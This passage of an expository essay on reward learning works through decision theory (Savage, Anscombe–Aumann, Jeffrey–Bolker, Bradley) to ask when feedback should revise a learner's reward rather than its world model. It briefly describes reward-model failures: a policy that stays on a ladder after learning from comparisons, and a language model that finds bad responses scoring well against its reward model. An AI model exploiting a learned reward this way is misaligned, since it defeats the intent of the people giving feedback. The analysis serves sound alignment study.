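# Separating Preference Revision from Belief Revision in Reward Learning

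## Beliefs, utilities and learned rewards

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what it should aim for from human feedback, instead of being given a goal by a programmer. Often a person gives this feedback by comparing two pieces of behaviour, or two answers to a question, and picking the better one. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, explains such a pick by how likely the person thinks the various outcomes are and how much she values them. Either can change without the other. A diner may stop going to a restaurant because she hears that the cook has left, even though her tastes are the same. She may also stop because she has tired of fish, without learning anything new about the restaurant.

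Many reward-learning systems use feedback to update only their estimate of what people want, while keeping their model of how the world works fixed. This is legitimate only under certain conditions, which a very small decision problem can illustrate.

### A choice about an umbrella

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. An act is something the person can do. A state is a way the world might be, which she does not control and may be unsure about. An outcome is what she ends up with when a given act meets a given state. In the version that Leonard Savage published in 1954, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it, people have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes, which keeps the two attitudes neatly apart. A number from 0 to 1, the subjective probability or credence, measures how likely the person takes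 a state to be. Another number, the utility, measures how much she values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, with each one weighted by the probability of its state:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

Suppose a person is going out for a walk and thinks the chance of rain is 0.3.

| Act | Dry (0.7) | Rain (0.3) | Expected utility |
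|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Leave it at home | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

She leaves the umbrella at home. The 0 and the 1 in the table are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Once they are fixed, the 0.6 means that she would be indifferent between carrying the umbrella and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of a dry walk without it and a 0.4 chance of a soaking.

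The next day she takes the umbrella. She may now put the chance of rain at 0.5, which lowers the value of going without the umbrella to 0.5, below the 0.6 for carrying it. This is belief revision, a change in her probabilities. Or she may have bought a lighter umbrella, which raises the value of carrying it to 0.8, above the 0.7 for going without. This is utility revision, a change in how much she values an outcome while her probabilities stay fixed. Both cases reverse her ranking of the two acts, and "preference change" covers any such reversal, whatever its cause.

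Her choice alone cannot show whether her belief or her utility changed. If p is her probability of rain and u is the utility of carrying the umbrella, she takes it when u is greater than 1 − p, so her choice depends only on whether p + u is greater than 1. The sum was 0.9 on the first day and is 1.1 on the second under either explanation.

A side bet tests p directly, because her choice does not depend on how much she minds carrying an umbrella. She chooses between winning a small cash prize if it rains and winning the same prize if a ticket drawn at random from a box of ten is one of the four winners. She will bet on rain if her probability of rain is 0.5 and choose the box if it is 0.3.

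The bet assumes that the prize is worth the same to her however the uncertain event turns out, an assumption the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes explicit for a similar bet on a coin. If the prize were a free taxi ride instead of cash, it might be worth 1 to her in the rain and 0.5 on a dry day. If she thinks the probability of rain is 0.3, she then expects 0.3 from betting on rain and 0.4 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.26 from the box. She bets on rain, and an observer who assumed the ride was worth the same to her in either weather would wrongly conclude that she thinks the probability of rain is above 0.4.

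### Bayes' rule

For belief revision there is a standard rule. If H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence, the probability of H after seeing E should be

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Say the walker starts at 0.3 for rain and then notices dark clouds, which in her experience precede 70 per cent of wet walks and 30 per cent of dry ones. Rain with clouds has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Dry weather with clouds has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 as well. Her probability of rain should therefore rise to 0.5, and she should fetch the umbrella. The rule says nothing about the lighter umbrella. It governs probabilities, and how much she values an outcome is an input to her decision that clouds do not touch.

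Someone watching her can use the same rule to reason about her. One hypothesis is that her belief changed to 0.5, and the other is that her utility changed to 0.8. Both predict with certainty that she will take the umbrella, so seeing her take it doesn't change the odds between them. The cash bet is good evidence because the hypotheses predict opposite answers.

### Markov decision processes

The umbrella decision takes a single step. Researchers model behaviour over many steps as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function r(s, a) scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. "State" means something slightly different here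 than in Savage's theory, where the agent has no influence over the state. In a Markov decision process, the agent's actions help determine the next state.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the parts with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The physics of the room determines the transitions. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, should maximize total reward over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

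The value function gives the total future reward an agent can expect from a state. If a is the action its policy picks in state s, then

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The transition probabilities stand inside this formula, and so value depends on beliefs about what follows as well as on reward. Take a room at 65°F. If the heater warms it by a degree per step, reward is three steps away. If the boiler is broken, and the room can only cool, no reward will ever come and the value of the state is zero. The reward function is the same in both cases. Chess makes the point too: Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives a won position a reward of 1, a lost one −1 and every other position 0, so that a queen matters to a player only as a means to winning. A position with an extra queen has high value and no reward. (Writers on AI also use "value" for a moral principle, an ambiguity that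 Lambert complains about. Here "value function" always has the numerical sense.)

A learner's world model is its representation of the states and transitions. Roughly, the world model plays the role of beliefs and the reward function plays the role of utilities.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Chess is unusual in that anyone can write its reward down. For most tasks nobody can, and so people compare examples instead. The usual way to turn comparisons into a reward is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a hidden score rᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

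P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). With equal scores the judge picks either item half the time. A lead of one point gives the better item 73 per cent of the picks, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Only differences matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no probability.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the data. The loss is 0.13 if the model gave the judge's pick a probability of 0.88, and 2.13 if it gave it 0.12. When the items are stretches of behaviour, the score is typically the partial return, the sum of the rewards along the stretch. Van Roy credits Christiano and colleagues with popularising this in 2017. A reward model is a reward function learned through such a procedure, usually a neural network.

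*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach back to expected-utility theory. Its common model of human choice, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is zero for random choice and approaches infinity for perfect choice. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the hidden score is β times an expected utility, which already depends partly on the person's beliefs.

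Suppose β is 10 in the umbrella example. At first the walker takes the umbrella with probability σ(10 × (0.6 − 0.7)) = 0.27. If her probability of rain rises to 0.5, the figure becomes σ(10 × (0.6 − 0.5)) = 0.73. If instead the umbrella's utility rises to 0.8, it becomes σ(10 × (0.8 − 0.7)), which is also 0.73. This is a failure of identification, because even unlimited records of her umbrella-carrying would not separate the two explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that the formula describes people, whose errors (framing effects and loss aversion, for instance) are systematic and not just noise.

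The confusion has practical effects. Van Roy recounts one of the 2017 experiments, in which people compared clips of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The resulting policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. On his account, people chose clips partly for what they expected to happen next, so the fitted reward function treated value as reward and gave reward for the ladder itself. He also presents a three-state example in which a penalized stepping stone leads to a large reward that takes a long time to reach again. If that reward is large enough and the wait long enough, mixing even a little value into the learned reward means that the best policy under it stays on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible result.

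### How a language model learns from a reward model

The best-known use of all this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the method behind the first version of ChatGPT. Lambert describes three steps, with figures from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed. Developers first train a language model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses. They then collect comparisons between responses (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts) and fit a reward model to them. Finally the language model writes responses to a further set of prompts, 31,000 in InstructGPT's case, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise

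average score − λ × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities over texts have moved from their starting values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model optimized hard enough against it will find bad responses that score well.

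The usual set-up has no state transitions. A prompt comes from a dataset, the response receives one score, and the episode ends. So there is no separate world model to hold fixed. The system's representation of the world is in the language model's weights. InstructGPT's reward model started from the instruction-trained language model, with a small added layer that outputs a single number.

RLHF is now one stage of training among several. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, mentions an alternative called *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the language model on comparisons without an explicit reward model. Developers can also do without comparisons where a program can check every answer, as the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains for its own model. But learned rewards remain in use. *Rufus-Air*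 (2026), an open training recipe, takes its rewards from a publicly available reward model, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text.

### What the division requires

The Bradley–Terry formula can be used with quantities other than rewards. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) replaces the reward with the log-probability of a stretch of behaviour under a world model, so that each comparison corrects the model's transitions instead. In the paper's maze example, one imagined run reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps around it. A person may pick the short run when asked which does better at the task, but the long one when asked which is more realistic. The recorded choice has the same form in both cases, so only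 the question determines whether the learner should revise its reward or its transitions.

Comparisons are an inefficient way to learn physics. World models trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match the error from 1,000 observed transitions, and a program, not people, made those comparisons by measuring distance from the truth. Still, comparisons can carry information about the world, so a learner that treats them all as evidence only about reward is making a substantive assumption.

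May a learner treat feedback as changing only the reward? A justified yes has five requirements:

1. Choices determine beliefs and utilities separately. Records of umbrella-carrying fail this test. Savage proved that a rich enough set of preferences passes it, provided they obey his axioms.
2. The learner knows the evaluator's beliefs or models them. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a person who wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. She will favour a step to the left, though she sees nothing good about the left edge in itself. Their remedy is to add her own estimate of future reward to the score.
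3. Feedback carries no news about the world. If a resident rejects a route because she knows that the bridge on it is closed, the learner should revise its map and leave its estimate of her tastes alone.
4. The reward's inputs keep their meaning. A reward function assigns numbers to states as the learner represents them. The person may carve the situation up differently, as Van Roy points out, and the learner's own representation may change as it learns.
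5. The learner does not steer what it learns. A system that can choose which of two people to consult, and can predict what each will answer, is in a position to pick its own reward.

These requirements concern what a learner could justifiably conclude from its data. A neural network must also keep facts and values separate in practice, and the training loss does not specifically encourage this. Each comparison adjusts the difference between two scores, which can change any weights that affect that difference, including those that encode the network's representation of the world.

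## When choices determine beliefs and utilities separately

An observer cannot tell from umbrella-carrying alone whether a walker has revised her probability of rain or her utilities. Decision theorists have asked what the observer could learn by knowing how she would choose between any two options, including bets that nobody will ever offer her. Savage's 1954 theorem is the classic reason for thinking that these choices would determine her probabilities and utilities separately. But that conclusion depends on an assumption about her tastes that no record of her choices can test.

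### What Savage proved

Savage starts with only a ranking of acts. An act is any assignment of outcomes to states, so the ranking covers every bet one could describe. He then lays down axioms that a rational ranking should satisfy, most of which require consistency. For example, the ranking must be complete and free of cycles, and if two acts have the same outcome in some states, only the other states may affect the choice between them. Another axiom ensures that the states divide finely enough for bets to measure probabilities precisely. Two axioms, Savage's P3 and P4, require tastes to be independent of states.

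Under P3, someone who prefers one outcome to another must keep that preference whichever event she supposes has happened, as long as she thinks the event possible. If she prefers tea to coffee, she prefers it in the rain and in the sun. Under P4, her choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the prize. If she would rather win £10 on rain than on fog, she would also rather win a book on rain than on fog. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains that Savage tests whether two events are equally probable by swapping the prizes attached to them and seeing whether the person minds, and that P4 ensures the result is the same for every pair of prizes.

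A ranking of acts that satisfies all the axioms has an expected-utility representation, which assigns a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome so that the person always ranks the act with the higher expected utility first. Savage proved that these probabilities are unique. The utilities are also unique, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann reached the same conclusion in 1963 with a shorter argument. They assumed that some chances are public knowledge, like those of a roulette wheel, and let acts award spins of the wheel instead of plain outcomes. Comparisons between spins then measure utility, and comparisons between a bet and a spin measure probability, much as the lottery and the box of tickets did in the umbrella example. Their main axiom, independence, requires that a person who prefers one act to another still prefer it after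 both are mixed with the same third act in the same proportion. A monotonicity axiom replaces Savage's P3. It requires that an act be at least as good overall as another if it awards at least as good a spin in every state, with the same ranking of spins applying in all states.

### Tastes that vary with the state

Both theorems single out one probability only among representations in which each outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose there are two states, and a person's choices fit probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 with a utility of x for a prize in either state. They fit probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 equally well, if the prize has a utility of 0.625x in the first state and 2.5x in the second:

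0.8 × 0.625x₁ + 0.2 × 2.5x₂ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the utilities, on the original scale, of whatever she receives in each state. Every act has the same expected utility on both accounts, so no choice between acts can distinguish the two accounts. More generally, multiplying the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s) keeps expected utilities the same when any other probabilities q replace p, as long as neither p nor q gives a state probability zero.

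The rescaled account doesn't break any axiom. As Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, the ranking of acts is unchanged, so it still satisfies P3 and P4. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, distinguishes state-independent preferences, which are a pattern in choices that P3 and P4 require, from state-independent utilities, which are a hypothesis about which of the many representations describes the person. A failure of P3 or P4 shows up in the person's choices, but when both axioms hold, it is easy to take the hypothesis for granted. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that Savage's probabilities therefore give Bayesian statistics no foundation in behaviour.

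An example that Baccelli takes from Mark Schervish and colleagues shows how arbitrary the hypothesis can be. In a version with dollars and euros, someone is indifferent between receiving $100 if an event E happens and $100 if it does not. A dollar buys one euro if E happens and half a euro otherwise. Two analysts both take utility to be proportional to money. The first assumes that a dollar has the same utility whether or not E happens, and concludes that E has a probability of 1/2. The second assumes this of a euro instead. In euros, the same person is indifferent between €100 if E happens and €50 if it does not, so the second analyst concludes that the probability is 1/3. Both assume that utility does not vary with the state, but they disagree about the probability because they apply the assumption to different currencies.

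Aumann discussed the problem with Savage by letter, and Tsakas adapts the example they used. A man is paralysed and may or may not recover within the year. His wife is indifferent about buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. With the policy, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he does not, so if a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her probability that he recovers is 0.9. But she may well value money more if he is healthy. If a dollar is then worth twice as much to her, her indifference implies a probability of 9/11, or about 0.82. Savage replied that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it", at least until something better came along.

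The cash bet in the umbrella example has the same gap. The walker's probability of rain could be 0.6 instead of 0.3, with everything, including cash, worth half as much to her in the rain and 1.75 times as much on a dry day. She would make all the same choices, including the one between the bet and the box of tickets.

Tsakas notes that separating beliefs from utilities doesn't matter for predicting more choices of the same kind, because all the representations give the same predictions. It matters to anyone who wants to use the beliefs or the utilities on their own. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives the example of people who do not wear seat belts. The remedy is a better belt if they find the belts uncomfortable, but information if they think that only reckless drivers have accidents.

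A reward learner is in a similar position. Suppose a person's probabilities for two states are 0.5 and 0.5, the learner's world model has 0.8 and 0.2, and the learner assumes that she shares its probabilities. It can fit her choices perfectly by concluding that she cares four times as much about outcomes in the second state as in the first, and it cannot detect the error from her choices. If the learner later discovers that the states are equally likely and corrects its world model but not the reward, it will give the second state four times the weight she would want relative to the first.

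### Data that would separate them

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 to look at people who can influence which state comes about. Economists call this moral hazard, and the usual example is a driver who takes less care once she has insurance. Such a person will exert her influence differently depending on what she has bet on, so different acts come with different probabilities. Say that two states have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 under one act and 0.8 and 0.2 under another. A rival account that multiplies the probabilities of the two states by k₁ and k₂ has to divide the utilities by the same numbers, and its probabilities must still add up to 1 under both acts:

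0.5k₁ + 0.5k₂ = 1

0.8k₁ + 0.2k₂ = 1

The only solution is k₁ = k₂ = 1, which means no rescaling. With a single act, there would be one equation and infinitely many solutions.

Baccelli proves a general version. It requires the person's acts to induce as many linearly independent probability distributions over the states as there are states, which roughly means that she can shift the probabilities in every direction. Drèze's extra data are therefore bets by people with considerable control over what they are betting on, though the observer need not see how they exert it. The proof also assumes that one way of exerting influence is no more burdensome to her than another, and that the utilities in a state do not change from act to act. Another 2019 paper by Baccelli concludes that influence over events is not enough in general. Tsakas observes that the method also cannot identify beliefs about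 settled facts, such as whether it rained yesterday, because nobody can influence them.

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler ask the person about options that nobody could offer her. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), they derive probabilities and utilities without restricting how tastes in one state relate to tastes in another. Their improved version, published under the same title in 2016, uses the usual ranking of acts and a second ranking of lotteries over state-prize pairs, with the chances stipulated in the question. The two rankings must agree about prizes within any one state.

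The paralysed man's wife might compare two such lotteries, each giving her husband an even chance of recovery. One adds $1,000 if he recovers, and the other adds $2,000 if he does not. Her own opinion of his chances does not affect her choice, so if she is indifferent, a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well. Combined with her indifference about the insurance, this gives the figure of 0.82. *State-Dependent Utilities*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, gets a unique answer from a similar imagined experiment, which determines both the prize and the state.

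Karni and Schmeidler's probabilities can differ from Anscombe and Aumann's even for someone whose preferences do not vary with the state. Karni and Philippe Mongin argue in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* that, in this case, Karni and Schmeidler's probabilities are the ones that represent the person's beliefs. But the extra data are answers to hypothetical questions, which economists who want beliefs to rest on observed choices do not accept as evidence. This objection seems less serious in reward learning, where people routinely judge behavior that nobody will carry out.

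Jay Lu works with real choices, but he needs many of them and has to vary what the chooser knows. *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), UC Irvine's announcement of a talk on an early version, gives his two assumptions, that the agent follows Bayes' rule and that signals affect her beliefs but not her tastes. An observer who knows her preferences before a signal, and how often she makes each choice after it, can then work out her prior probabilities, how informative her signals are and her state-dependent utilities. The published version, *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019), shows that choice frequencies under two information treatments are enough if one treatment is strictly more informative than the other. If the observer already knows how reliable the signals are, one treatment is enough.

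To see how frequencies can help, suppose a test is positive 90 per cent of the time in the first state and 20 per cent in the second. An agent with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 expects a positive result 55 per cent of the time, and one with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 expects it 76 per cent of the time. An observer who cannot see the results may still see how often the agent makes the choice that a positive result would lead to. If that is about 55 per cent of the time, it is evidence against the rescaled account. This method uses the observed frequency in place of the agent's expectation, so it would presumably give wrong results for an agent who is mistaken about how common each state is.

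UCLA's *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* describes one application that Lu has in mind. A hiring manager turns down applicants from a minority group, perhaps because he dislikes the group or because he believes its members are less qualified. The employer then introduces a test, so the manager sees scores as well as interviews. This better information about each applicant will change whom he hires if his beliefs were the obstacle, but not if he was acting out of dislike. One could similarly compare loan officers' decisions before and after automated credit scoring. The method needs many independent cases, so it cannot be applied to a single event such as one man's recovery or the next election.

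Lu assumes that signals change beliefs but not tastes, which is the opposite of the assumption in reward learning that feedback changes the reward but not the world model. Lu's assumption is easier to defend when the signal is a credit score. But in both cases someone has to decide, on grounds other than the choices, whether a given piece of information can change beliefs or preferences.

Tsakas offers a newer method that suits one-off events and needs little data. It adds a second uncertain matter, the proxy, in which the person has no stake of her own once the state is settled. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug and a 50 per cent chance of a placebo. His wife cares greatly whether he recovers. If he has recovered, though, it is all the same to her which pill he took, and likewise if he has not, so ordinary bets can measure her probabilities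 about the pill in each case. Say she gives a probability of 0.8 that he had the drug if he recovers, and 0.4 if he does not. Only one probability of recovery, 0.25, makes these average out at the known 50 per cent:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

With the placebo, his chance of recovery is 0.05 out of 0.50, or 0.1. Since a placebo changes nothing, this is also the chance she gave him before anyone mentioned the trial. Tsakas compares the method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption with a more plausible one about a different variable. The method still assumes that she has no stake in the pill, that she thinks the placebo makes no difference, and that she accepts the 50 per cent figure, and ordinary choices cannot confirm any of these.

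The last option is to give up expected utility. Mononen calls the failure of identification a "knife-edge case" that arises because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. Someone so averse to uncertainty that she judges every act by its worst case will buy insurance until she is equally well off in both states. Her purchase therefore shows which amounts of money have equal utility in the two states. Baccelli also finds that beliefs can be identified in models of this sort, but he warns that the identified "beliefs" may be a mixture of belief and attitudes such as aversion to uncertainty. The result is of little use to a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model of choice, because that model is based on expected utility.

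### Probability and desirability on the same propositions

Savage can ask about any bet because his acts can assign any outcome to any state. Broome's example is a bet that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin can't control the weather, so anyone ranking this bet has to imagine a world where causes work differently. Richard Jeffrey devised a theory without such bets, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave it axioms in the 1960s.

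Their theory also does away with the distinction between acts, states and outcomes. All of them are propositions, such as "I have a swim with friends", and every proposition has both a probability P and a desirability V, roughly how welcome the news would be that it is true. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true. If A is the swim, A₁ the swim with a cramp and A₂ the swim without one, then

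V(A) = [P(A₁)V(A₁) + P(A₂)V(A₂)] / P(A)

The swim with a cramp divides in turn into drowning and not drowning. Bolker assumes that every proposition divides further in this way, so the worth of every outcome depends on probabilities. Desirabilities therefore correspond to values in reinforcement learning, and nothing corresponds to a reward.

Bolker proved that a ranking of propositions that satisfies his axioms has a representation of this kind. It is less unique than Savage's. If P and V represent the ranking, then so do

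P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0. This makes V′ rise whenever V rises, so the ranking stays the same.
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is bound to be true, such as "it rains or it doesn't". This keeps the probability of T at 1.
- cV(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A that could be true. This keeps all probabilities positive.

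If c is zero, the probabilities don't change and only the zero and the unit of desirability can, as in Savage's theory. Any other c mixes desirability into probability. This works because probabilities add up across mutually exclusive propositions, and so do the products P × V, as the numerator in the formula for V(A) shows. A weighted sum of the two also adds up this way, so it can serve as a probability as long as it stays positive.

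Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, illustrates the effect with a traveller at a fork. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandit country. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The four combinations of path and world each have a probability of 1/4. (Her own choice of path is a proposition in this theory, and has a probability like any other.) The table shows what happens with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1:

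| Path and world | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |

Originally, going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right has a desirability of −0.25. After the transformation they are 0.22 and −0.29, so the traveller still prefers going left. The probability of Left World is 1/2 in both versions, but the probability of Left World *given that she goes left* rises from 1/2 to 0.375/0.5625 = 2/3. Given that she goes right, it falls to 2/7. On the new account, she treats her choice of path as evidence about which world she is in, although she ranks everything as before.

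This freedom has limits. Desirabilities in the example run from −1 to 1, so c has to lie between −1 and 1 to keep the probabilities positive, and the probability of Left World given that she goes left has to stay below 0.8. A proposition exactly as desirable as T keeps its original probability whatever c is. Savage's framework without state-independent utilities is much more permissive and allows any nonzero probabilities.

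### Is the division a convention?

Demski takes the transformations to show that the line between probability and utility is partly conventional. On his view, an agent has expectations of value about everything, and there is some leeway in how to divide them into beliefs and desires. He thinks axioms like Savage's cheat by ruling the transformations out. If he is right, this matters beyond decision theory. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if it replaced their false beliefs with true ones and treated their values with more respect. The corrections this proposal allows depend on where the line falls between beliefs and values.

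One reply is that the leeway disappears if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. With V(T) set to 0, d must be 1, and a c of just 0.001 would give a negative probability to any proposition with a desirability below −1,000. A negative c would do the same to propositions with high enough desirabilities. So c must be 0, which makes the probabilities unique. The mathematics is sound, but the premise is hard to assess. Broome observes that Jeffrey's test for such preferences is "intuitively opaque", and that a scale without a limit at one end need not involve anything extremely good or bad, because a permitted transformation can give it limits at both ends. Also, no finite list of choices could show that someone's desirabilities are unlimited in both directions.

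Richard Bradley, who also models how preferences change, restores uniqueness by requiring more preferences. In *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), he treats the non-uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory as a case of a general problem, that behaviour underdetermines the beliefs and desires behind it. He has the agent rank conditionals, sentences of the form "if A, then B", by how much she would like each to be true. He takes the probability of a conditional to be the probability of B given A. Well-known proofs show that no ordinary proposition can behave like this, so he lets what a conditional expresses vary with the context. A rational ranking of conditionals then fixes a unique probability, and a desirability unique up to the choice of scale.

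The fork example shows why conditionals are useful here, because the two accounts of the traveller give different probabilities to "if I go left, this is Left World", 1/2 on one and 2/3 on the other. But Bradley, much like Savage, gets uniqueness by assuming that the agent has a richer set of preferences. The theorem answers Demski only if people have stable preferences among conditionals, and a learner would have to collect those preferences before using the result.

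Something other than choice can also fix the probabilities. If the traveller knows that her path neither influences nor indicates which world she is in, then path and world must be independent, and in this example independence forces c to be zero. Savage builds in such a requirement when he makes the probabilities of states independent of acts. What Demski calls cheating could equally be knowledge about how the world works.

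Wrong probabilities can still lead to correct choices after new evidence arrives, provided the utilities of all the options are rescaled to match. A discussion of *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* includes the objection that they cannot. A founder whose company has a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion may find it more comforting to think of a 90 per cent chance of $1 billion. Evidence that favours success by two to one should raise the 10 per cent to about 18, which nearly doubles the expected profit, but it raises the 90 per cent only to about 95. The objection fails as it stands because the founder has rescaled only the company's payoff. She also has to rescale what her other options are worth to her if the company succeeds and if it fails. Once she does, her choices stay correct, because Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of probabilities by the same factors.

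Her forecasts, however, do not. Among many companies like hers, about one in ten will succeed, not nine in ten. Likewise, if the worlds are independent of the path, a traveller who repeatedly goes left will find herself in Left World half the time, not two-thirds of it. Outcomes can therefore be evidence against probabilities that fit every choice.

People can also report what they believe. The same post describes two hypothetical donors who start making identical grants to AI alignment research, one because she now thinks it more likely to work and the other because she now values success more. Asking both for a forecast would distinguish them, provided they answer honestly. Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, goes further and argues that a person's true probability makes sense only as something basic, which she reveals by telling us.

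Of the replies to Demski, this appeal to independent evidence is the most useful for reward learning. It makes the division between beliefs and utilities conventional only relative to choices, and a learner can have other data. It also implies that no number of comparisons will be enough on their own. Forecasts and frequencies give different information, however. A track record shows which probabilities are accurate, but if someone chose using inaccurate probabilities, the learner has to interpret the choice using those.

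## Three ways a preference can be revised

When a person's choices change, economists often look for an explanation that doesn't involve a change in her tastes. George Stigler and Gary Becker defended this as a general policy in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and similar across people, and to explain changes in behaviour by prices, incomes, and what people know or have learned to do. For example, if someone listens to more and more classical music, Stigler and Becker would say that practice has made her better at getting enjoyment from each hour of listening, and that her underlying tastes have not changed.

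Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, asks how far this policy can go. Classical conditioning, the simplest of his models, explains every change of preference by new information. Jeffrey conditioning also lets the person's prior beliefs change, and generalised conditioning lets her basic desires change too. Stigler and Becker are right only if every change of preference can be explained without generalised conditioning.

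A woman who used to eat fish may have stopped because she learned that it contains mercury, because she came to distrust the inspectors who approved it, or because she came to care about fish.

### Conditional desirability

The models use Jeffrey's probabilities P and desirabilities V, with V(T) set to zero for convenience. T is certain to be true, so learning it is no news. Good news therefore has positive desirability, and bad news has negative desirability.

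Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, also needs a measure of how welcome X would be on the supposition that A is true. He defines this conditional desirability as

V(X | A) = V(A and X) − V(A)

If sunshine tomorrow is worth 1 and a picnic in the sunshine is worth 5, then the picnic is worth 4 supposing that it will be sunny. Bradley defends the formula by arguing that anyone who violates it can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose someone would pay £5 for sun and a picnic together, but only £1 for the sun and £3 for the picnic once sun is certain. A trader could sell her the pair for £5 and buy it back in two steps for £4. Bradley admits that the argument is rough, since nobody can sell sunshine.

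Some writers, including Jeffrey, use V(A and X) itself as the conditional desirability. This ranks options in the same order as the definition that subtracts V(A), but the two definitions differ on which attitudes have changed when a person's preferences change. Bradley imagines someone who decides to get fit and comes to like the long walk to work. Walking and phoning her mother on the way is now more attractive to her simply because walking is. Her attitude to the phone call, supposing that she walks, may be unchanged, and only the definition that subtracts V(A) reflects this.

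### Three reasons to stop eating fish

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the fish on sale contains a harmful amount of mercury. She is as likely to have fish tonight as lentils, and her choice of dinner gives her no evidence about the mercury.

| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, mercury | 0.05 | −8.5 |
| Fish, no mercury | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Lentils, mercury | 0.05 | −0.5 |
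| Lentils, no mercury | 0.45 | −0.5 |

Fish has a desirability of 0.1 × (−8.5) + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.5. Lentils have a desirability of −0.5 regardless of what is in the fish, so she prefers fish.

**Classical conditioning.** She reads a laboratory report and becomes certain that the fish contains mercury. If A is what she has learned, and Q and W are her new probabilities and desirabilities, then

Q(X) = P(X | A)

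W(X) = V(X | A)

She adopts the attitudes she already had supposing there was mercury. The news has a desirability of −4.5, the average of −8.5 and −0.5. Subtracting that from each option gives fish a new desirability of −8.5 + 4.5 = −4 and lentils −0.5 + 4.5 = 4.

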